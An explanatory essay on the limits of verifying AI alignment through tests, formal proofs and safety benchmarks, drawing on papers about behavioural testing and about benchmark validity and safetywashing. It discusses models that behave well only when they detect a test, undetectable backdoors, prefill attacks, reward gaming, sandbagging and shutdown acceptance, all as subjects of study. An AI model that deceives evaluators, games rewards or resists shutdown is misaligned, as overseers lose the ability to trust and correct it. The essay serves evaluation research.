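The two answers also settle infinitely many other choices. For example, the robot must prefer a route that is three minutes faster and uses the same amount of fuel, because (3, 0) is (−1, 2) plus twice (2, −1). But an owner who values a minute and a litre equally would accept a route that is one minute slower and saves 1.5 litres, while a robot with weights (1, 0.6) passes both tests and rejects this route, because −1 + 1.5 × 0.6 is −0.1. Passing is therefore sufficient to show that the robot agrees with the owner on the tested choices and any that follow from them, but not on every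 trade-off.

Passing a test is not always necessary for alignment either. Suppose an owner likes the coast road and the hill road equally, and wants the robot to stay out of the swamp. A robot that ranks the coast road first, the swamp second and the hill road last will always take the coast road if all three are open. It is aligned by the definition above, but it fails a test of whether it prefers the hill road to the swamp. In process tracing, this is called a smoking-gun test because passing it is sufficient to show alignment but not necessary.

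A tester can get the necessary information by reading the robot's weights, asking for its reward in a few states, or asking which of two routes it prefers. All three assume that the results reflect the weights the robot acts on. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same reward. The number two is a little misleading, because the tester designs both environments and each query returns the robot's complete plan for one of them.

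In a driving simulator with computer-generated preferences, Brown and colleagues' best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues call the shared, weighted features their biggest assumption, but note that the features can be as complex as necessary and that a neural network can learn them. That makes the assumption more flexible, but it doesn't show that a language model acts on one fixed set of weights for those features.

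### What happens if the weights can change

Suppose the delivery robot uses weights of (1, 1) for routes that involve a sacrifice and (−1, −1) for routes that don't. It scores the routes in the first two tests 1 each and passes both, but it scores the third route −2 and rejects it. Every answer fits a weighted sum, but the weights differ between routes, so adding the first two conditions no longer gives the third. The owner now has to run the third test and every other test whose answer used to follow from the first two.

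The problem is worse for a tester who can only watch what the robot does and knows nothing about how it chooses. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment in this case. Their proof uses a robot that acts at random. If half of its possible actions are right, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 right in a row. The chance that every observed action is right shrinks with more observations but never reaches zero.

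Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that the problem Barnett and Thiergart found with honeypots applies to every finite test of behaviour. A perfect record can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when there are signs of a test. The theorem assumes that models of the second kind are possible and that testers see only outputs. It doesn't show that any particular model is of that kind, or how likely this is. Santos-Grueiro accepts that such tests are informative, but argues that telling the two kinds apart would require evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs, such as its internal signals.

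### Testing every input

A tester who can run every possible input needs no assumption about untested cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks were right on 99.92% of them on average, with no sampling error because every input was tested. A network with that accuracy still gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, and a test of 520 random inputs would miss all of these errors about two times in three.

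This approach quickly becomes impractical. With 20 numbers instead of four, the same task would have about 10³⁶ inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Real prompts can be far longer, and if the model's output varies randomly between runs, running each prompt once would not be enough.

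Designers can make exhaustive testing possible by restricting the inputs a system accepts. A model that reads only a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a developer could test them all. The result would hold as long as the model stayed the same and the form remained the only way to reach it.

Gross and colleagues also found shorter proofs by studying how the networks worked. The networks gave more weight to larger numbers and copied the number with the most weight. Checking the parts responsible for these steps separately guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% with about 4 million times less computation than a full run. Another proof cut the computation by a further factor of 16 but guaranteed only 70%. The guarantees weaken because a proof uses the worst case for any part of the network that it doesn't explain. These proofs derive the link between tested and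 untested inputs from the network's own parameters, so the tester doesn't have to assume it.

### Proofs about a range of inputs

Mathematical verification can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation. Suppose a controller computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* each range from 0 to 1, and engineers want to check that the result never exceeds 3. Since 2*x* is at most 2 and *y* is at least 0, the result never exceeds 2. This proves the property for every input in the stated range, but not for inputs outside it, such as *x* = 5.

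Some programs that verify neural networks layer by layer save time by using rough bounds. For example, if *x* is between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately will conclude only that the result is between −1 and 1. Such a program can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, so its proofs are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

A language model that picks its words at random can give different responses to the same prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt is acceptable. Its program explores the possible responses token by token, starting with the most probable, and a second program marks each complete response as acceptable or not. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 90%, the unacceptable ones have 2%, and the remaining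 8% is unexplored, then the chance of an acceptable response is between 90% and 98%, with no sampling error.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget as a sampling method, they could prove that a prompt exceeded a chosen level of risk for up to 7.6 times as many prompts. Each proof covers a single prompt and relies on the program that marks the responses, so if that program marks a harmful answer as safe, the bounds also count it as safe. To draw conclusions about many prompts, they took a random sample of them, so the statistical limits on clean runs apply again.

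### From a model's output to its effects

Even a perfect proof about a model's output doesn't show what will happen when someone acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the proof with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The paper argues that testing alone is inadequate for high-risk systems because conclusions from tests depend on the test inputs resembling those in real use.

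The ranking of world models starts at level 0, with no model, and rises through simulators that nobody can inspect to models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want.

The proposal moves much of the risk into the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for part of this risk. If the probability that the world model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Verification can't establish ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

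Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate world models are possible. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules, and that it would be very hard to collect enough data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the software would run correctly but not that the craft would land. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI-written software. Adding detail to a model can make it match the world more closely, but certifying a complete match would require showing that the more detailed model leaves out nothing important. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that even when a system predicts well, errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions.

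Writing the specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, argues that a world model can be imprecise if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if the readings contradict the model. Any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and Guaranteed Safe AI makes them explicit. Mistaken assumptions are then easier to find, though any that go unnoticed are still just as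 dangerous.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. The post still aims to contain AI systems that could manipulate people, and one commenter asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. The post also suggests proving that a virus can't infect people by modelling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this sort of modelling would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

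Dalrymple leads a programme on guaranteed safety funded by the British research agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme would stop paying teams to develop specialised AI for the work, because general models were acquiring the skills anyway. It would instead expand its verification tools, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The programme's May 2026 update, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, confirmed the focus on tools and cybersecurity. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to the critics. But their objections are also weakest for software, because people write its rules and a proof can refer to them directly.

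### What impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI system safe, and they often cite Rice's theorem (1953). As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

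The proof can be adapted to show that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print instructions for a weapon. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P without displaying its output and prints the instructions if and only if P finishes. Running the checker on the second program would then reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

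Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses it to argue against lasting guarantees for general AI. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions against reading it as a claim about each particular case. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is plainly safe. A single finite network with limits on the length of its inputs and outputs has a finite number of cases, so a tester could in principle check them all. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts are far too many to test in practice.

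*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the related question of whether any input will make a transformer encoder, a network that processes text, give a particular result. No algorithm can answer this for every idealised encoder. An algorithm can answer it if the encoder stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but in some cases the time required grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

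An agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory is closer to the arbitrary programs in Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that always stop after a finite number of steps. Designers also have to limit the length of the inputs. Otherwise, a program could take a number *n*, run P for *n* steps, and print the weapon instructions if P has finished by then. It would stop for every *n*, but whether any *n* makes it print the instructions would still depend on whether P ever finishes.

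Other impossibility results rest on strict definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that made one false claim in a billion would not be safe by this definition, so the proof doesn't rule out a highly capable system that is very rarely wrong. After an earlier computability argument drew press attention, CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the result did not preclude practical work on safety. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) identifies a more practical obstacle. It proves that, under standard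 cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant flaws in some classifiers that no feasible inspection will detect.

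## Whether a score measures the property it is named after

The calculations for clean runs and the proofs about every input both show how often a model's answers satisfy the scoring rule. Neither shows whether the rule measures the property the score is named after, such as "refusal", "honesty" or "fairness". Suppose a benchmark counts a refusal whenever an answer contains no working instructions for a crime. A model that refuses will score well, but so will one that misunderstands the question, or tries to help and gets the chemistry wrong. The score correctly counts harmless answers but is a poor measure of refusal.

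Psychologists have long had this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and the degree to which a score reflects it is the score's construct validity. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish constructs from criteria, which people can measure directly. Whether a model refuses fifty particular requests is a criterion, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. A model that solves mathematics olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, even if it doesn't reason like a human expert, which would take far more evidence to show.

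### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations, and that researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores fit that network. For a refusal score, researchers might expect safety training to raise the score and training that strips out a model's safeguards to lower it. They might also expect the score to agree with other tests of refusal and have little to do with arithmetic skill. If one of these expectations fails, either the test or the theory of refusal could be wrong, so validation takes many rounds.

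In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed the stricter condition that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation is not enough, because scores can rise with an attribute without being caused by it. A refusal benchmark would meet this condition only if models really differed in their tendency to refuse and scored higher because they had more of it. The model that gets the chemistry wrong shows how a benchmark can fail the condition, since its good score comes from ignorance.

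Michael Kane argued in 2013 that only an interpretation of a score, not the test itself, can be valid or invalid. Anyone who uses a score should set out the reasoning from the score to a decision and check each step. For a refusal score, the steps might be that the grader recognised refusals correctly, that the model would also refuse similar requests outside the test, that it would do so with real users, and that these refusals would prevent harm. The same score could support a comparison between two versions of a model and still be a bad reason to release either. Salaudeen and colleagues report that most specialists, and several professional bodies for educational and psychological testing, also tie validity to the claim being made, though they cite Borsboom as a dissenter.

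The accounts differ on a benchmark that adds up scores for several unrelated behaviours. Borsboom would deny that it measures an attribute, because no single attribute causes the total. Kane could accept the total as a summary of how many kinds of harmful request a model refuses, if nobody interprets it as more than that.

### How often benchmark designers check

Few benchmark designers supply the evidence that any of these accounts requires. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" among the reviewers' examples. Of all the benchmarks, 61.2% were meant to measure a combination of abilities.

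Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and even a suggestion by the designers that their tasks captured what users want counted as evidence. Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, the obvious check is to compare a benchmark with others that measure the same thing, and 35.2% of the papers did this. Just 16.0% used a statistical test or gave a margin of error when comparing models.

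The choice of items was also a weakness. Designers took every item from whatever datasets were at hand in 12.3% of cases, and some items in a further 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how it would handle larger numbers.

These percentages describe benchmarks in general, as only 8.1% of the sample concerned alignment. They are also approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review. It also records only what designers reported, so a benchmark whose designers offered no evidence may still be valid, which would have to be checked by examining its scores.

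### An audit of one refusal score

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the scores listed in June 2026 on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. The leaderboard averages each model's results on five datasets into one number. Four of the datasets contain harmful requests, and Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse such requests could explain the results. They call this tendency "harmful refusal", a name that HELM Safety's developers don't use.

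Three of the four datasets could not help answer the question because the 81 models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. Evaluators call such a test saturated. It may still measure refusal in weaker models, but it can't rank these 81. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

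That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. The audit used 398 of its items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

A low pass rate on one type of item has two possible explanations. The items may measure something different, or they may measure the same thing and be harder. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can separate the two. It places models and items on a common scale and gives the probability of a pass as

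*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))]

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The number *a*, called discrimination, describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For a model one point above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3.

This formula allows items to differ greatly, but as long as every *a* is positive, the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. If one model does better on direct requests and another does better on copyright, no single scale can describe both results, so each model needs two ability scores.

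Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models with different numbers of abilities to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%. They measured the error by log-loss, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 0.693 for giving every outcome a 50% probability. The best model with one ability had an error of 0.322, and a model with three abilities, for direct, embedded and copyright items, had an error of 0.258. This is roughly the difference between giving 72% and 77% probability to what happened. The three-ability model had the lower error in all five random splits of the data. A model with seven abilities, one for each subject area in HarmBench, had a slightly lower error of 0.255.

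Copyright accounts for much of the separation between abilities. Abilities on direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, while ability on copyright correlated at 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with embedded ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with declining dangerous requests.

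A model that refuses all 298 of the other requests but fails every copyright item scores 74.9%. A model that passes every copyright item but complies with 100 of the 298 gets the same score. Both would pass at a threshold of 70%, although the second complies with about a third of the harmful requests that most people have in mind when they talk about refusal.

When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the errors were 0.278 and 0.293, a gap of about one percentage point in the probability given to the actual result. This comparison is weak evidence. Its one-ability version was of a type that had an error of 0.470 on the full data, while a simpler version without the discrimination number had an error of 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the more flexible one, so it shouldn't be able to fit the training data better. It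 did, which suggests that the software hadn't found the best fit for the flexible version. The main result doesn't depend on this comparison, because three abilities also predicted better than one among the simpler versions, with errors of 0.263 and 0.330.

The audit included a second check, which exam boards use to find unfair questions. If refusal alone determines the results, two models with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and found 13 items on which models of equal ability performed differently depending on the developer. After they matched models separately on direct, embedded and copyright items, only one such item remained. The same would happen in a mathematics exam if one school taught more geometry. Its pupils would do better on the geometry questions than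 other pupils with the same total marks, and the difference would shrink once examiners compared pupils with equal marks in geometry.

Stewart and colleagues warn against taking the second check as proof that the developers don't differ, because matching models on copyright items alone can hide a true difference in how companies treat copyright. Models from one company also share training methods, so they are not independent. Both graders were language models, which can make mistakes. The results apply to HELM Safety's way of scoring HarmBench, which differs from the original, and to a pool whose latest dated model is from November 2025. The audit shows that more than one ability is involved, but not how many. It also doesn't test Borsboom's causal condition. The HarmBench average doesn't isolate a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, though such a tendency may well exist.

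### Whether tests with the same label agree

Another way to check a score is to compare it with other scores. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that a good test should agree with other tests of the same attribute (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different attributes (discriminant validity). They also advised measuring each attribute by several methods, since two questionnaires about anxiety may agree only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

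Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by stated aim, under labels such as "reasoning", "refusal" or "bias", and ran them on 53 models from 31 families. They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

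Eight benchmarks were excluded because their rankings were unreliable. Four were saturated, and the other four ranked models largely by whether they followed the answer format. In one of these, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on those questions.

Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but safety benchmarks often didn't, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a company's model could rise in the ranking on one refusal benchmark and fall on another. This gap in average correlation was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models are not the cause.

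Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A model that refused everything would get the top score on every refusal benchmark, much as a strategy of always answering "unsafe" outranked real models on R-Judge. A refusal score is therefore evidence of good judgement only alongside a test on harmless requests.

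Desai and colleagues also found that the method of scoring can matter more than the subject in predicting whether two tests agree. They compared tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict agreement.

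The last result is less striking than it looks, because language models graded all but one of the refusal tests in this comparison and none of the tests of reasoning or comprehension. The statistics could therefore hardly separate the effect of using a language model as grader from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, is more informative because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with free answers. Choosing the safer of two given answers may be a different skill from declining to write a dangerous one.

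The bias benchmarks offer cleaner evidence because several of them measure both race and gender bias in the same format. If gender bias is a real attribute of models, gender tests from two different benchmarks should agree more closely than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation was 0.72 higher for pairs of tests from the same benchmark than for pairs that shared a target group, so a model's rank depended more on who designed the test than on which group the bias was against.

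### Why weak agreement need not mean a bad test

Desai and colleagues caution against treating weak agreement between the parts of a score as proof that the score is poorly designed. Their example is the Apgar score, which midwives and doctors use to judge a newborn's condition by adding up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby can have a strong pulse and poor breathing, and nobody would discard the breathing test because its result differed from the pulse test. Two thermometers in the same room, however, should agree because both respond to the same temperature.

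Safety may combine several separate properties, as a newborn's condition does, rather than being a single quantity like temperature. In one study, the "refusal" label covers direct requests, requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and requests in German, French and Spanish. A company can train a model well to refuse direct requests in English and neglect the rest. Tests of these separate abilities would then rank models differently, even though each test could be accurate.

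Designers should repair the tests if they are bad, but if the concept has many sides, they should name each side and report it separately, because an average would hide a serious weakness. One way to tell which explanation is right is to write two independent tests of the same narrow behaviour, such as refusing direct requests for malware in English, and score them in the same way. If these still disagree, at least one is faulty. The existing benchmarks don't allow this comparison because, as Desai and colleagues complain, their designers seldom say exactly what they meant to measure.

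Agreement between tests can also mislead, because tests of different properties will rank models in a similar order if both properties depend on something else, such as general ability.

### Safety scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the capability results. They calculated the score's rank correlation with a wide range of safety benchmarks, after adjusting the scales so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

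| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
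| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and about half of the safety benchmarks had correlations in that range. A company could therefore raise its scores on those safety benchmarks simply by training a larger model and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

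Changing the formula can turn a safety score into a capability score. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. A model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0099, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

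A test can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. Models that know more may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA could measure a real safety property that improves with size. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve. Their finding is therefore mainly about whether a better score comes from safety research or from general gains in capability. As they also point out, a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a benchmark with random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

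Desai and colleagues later confirmed part of the pattern with more benchmarks and newer models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other kinds of safety test, but the average difference was only 0.04. More capable models did worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, so a company could not look safer on them by making its model more capable. Tests of refusal and over-refusal did not fit the pattern.

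The clearest case of a misnamed score in the study is accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The text doesn't say, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model may pick John because it is biased, or only because it misreads the text. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

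BBQ also has items whose text does supply the answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these items had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous items. Desai and colleagues averaged the two kinds, so their score may resemble reasoning tests largely because it includes ordinary reading questions. A company would probably measure bias better by reporting only the scores on ambiguous items.

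A fairness test from the DecodingTrust benchmark has a different flaw. The model has to predict from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it gets a lower score if its predictions differ between groups. Incomes do differ between groups, so a model with more knowledge of the world can score as less fair. Models that did better on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on this test. As a control, Desai and colleagues ran the same analysis on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and found that it resembled other over-refusal tests far more than any type of capability test.

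### What a valid refusal score would leave open

If designers solved all these problems, the score would rise only when a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests was stronger. Developers could then use it to compare two models, or to check whether new training had weakened that tendency, without worrying that the answer format or the model's general knowledge had caused the difference.

The score would still not show that refusing harmful requests makes the system safe. A user can split a dangerous request into questions that each look innocent, and a model that refuses every openly harmful request may answer all of them. An AI agent told to tidy a folder can delete the wrong files, even though nobody asked for anything harmful. Refusal is not always necessary for safety either, because a model that knows no chemistry could agree to help make a nerve agent and produce nothing that works.

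## When a result on one property supports a claim about another

People who rely on a good refusal score usually care about other properties too. For example, a company may know that its model answers honestly in conversation and want to claim that the model won't sabotage the software it helps write. Perhaps nobody has tested for sabotage, because it is rare or expensive to provoke. Whether the honesty result supports the claim depends on how honesty in conversation is connected to sabotage.

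A result on one property supports a claim about another most strongly when the first property entails the second. For example, a model that refuses requests for malware in every language must refuse them in French, so evidence that makes the broad claim 90% likely makes the claim about French at least 90% likely. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a model that refuses in French may still comply in Thai. Finite tests seldom establish a premise broad enough to entail a claim about an untested property, except in restricted settings like the delivery robot with fixed weights.

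Both properties may also have a common cause. Perhaps the model answers honestly because it has a general disposition against deceiving people, and the same disposition would keep it from hiding flaws in a program. This argument holds only if the disposition exists, it produced the good honesty score, and nothing about programming work overrides it.

Finally, the two properties may have gone together in earlier models. This argument doesn't need a theory of dispositions, but it does require that someone has measured both properties in enough models, that the new model resembles them, and that nothing done to the new model has changed the relation. A barometer illustrates the last requirement. Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms, so the needle helps predict the weather unless somebody moves it by hand.

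### How often a correlation misleads about one model

Even a strong correlation across many models leaves a lot of doubt about any one of them. Suppose two safety scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. Among models above the median on one score, the share below the median on the other is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

| Correlation | Share of models above the median on one score but below it on the other |
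|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.7 between two properties, which researchers would usually call strong, a buyer who judged one property by the other would be wrong about one model in four. This assumes that "safe" means above the median on the untested property and that a model passes by being above the median on the tested one. The test would then catch 75% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 25% of safe ones, so a pass would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by three. That is useful evidence, but Kaur's cautious regulator needed to divide those odds by a hundred.

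A very high score on the tested property is stronger evidence about the other property than a score slightly above the median. With the same correlation, a model at the 90th percentile on the tested property has about a 10% chance of being below the median on the other, while a model at the 60th percentile has a 40% chance.

These figures assume that we know the correlation, but most studies of AI models estimate it from a few dozen models or fewer. An estimate of 0.7 from 20 independent models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.87, so the true share of misleading cases could be between 16% and 38%. Models from the same developer are not independent, which widens the interval.

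### Evidence for a general alignment factor

If many safety properties share a common cause, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, looked for this pattern in 24 models from nine developers. They wrote or generated 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. Many scenarios increase the pressure on the model over several turns. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, then mentions raising $2 million for an earlier company.

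Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5. Petrova and Burden averaged each model's grades on each behaviour, then calculated the correlation between each pair of behaviours across models. Of these correlations, 95.3% were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54.

Petrova and Burden summarised the models' scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, called the first component, accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next component accounted for 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would account for more than about 14% of the variation only one time in 20. Petrova and Burden compare the result to the general factor in human intelligence tests and suggest that evaluators might use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies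 for alignment as a whole.

That would work better for some behaviours than for others. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the first component, and the square of the loading is the share of the behaviour's variation that the component accounts for.

| Behaviour tested | Loading | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Not gaming reward signals | 0.859 | 74% |
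| Refusing harmful content | 0.663 | 44% |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Accepting correction | 0.468 | 22% |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 5% |
| Supporting its own shutdown | −0.113 | 1% |

A general score would therefore predict strategic deception well but deliberate underperformance poorly. Some properties may have low loadings because nearly every model did well on them. The average grade for not underperforming was 4.83 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict. The general score is more clearly a poor guide to how well a model resists prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of the 24 models, at 4.66, but scored only 3.36 on prefill attacks, below the pass mark of 4.

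The negative loading in the last row would mean that models with high general scores did slightly worse on self-preservation, because the grading rules give a high score to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch. Petrova and Burden conclude the opposite, that models with high general scores show less self-preservation. With only 24 models, a loading this small is hard to tell from zero in any case.

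The general factor also has more than one possible cause. Among the 19 models with a published capability rating, the correlation between capability and the factor was 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the variation in the factor. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern for many individual safety benchmarks. Differences between developers could also produce the factor. A company that spends heavily on safety training may work on all 37 behaviours at once, and the behaviours would then rise and fall together across models without any single disposition inside the models. Petrova and Burden accept that their data can't rule this out. Correlations that arose this way would not hold for a company that trained its model only on the behaviours that leaderboards report.

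### A weaker factor across different tests

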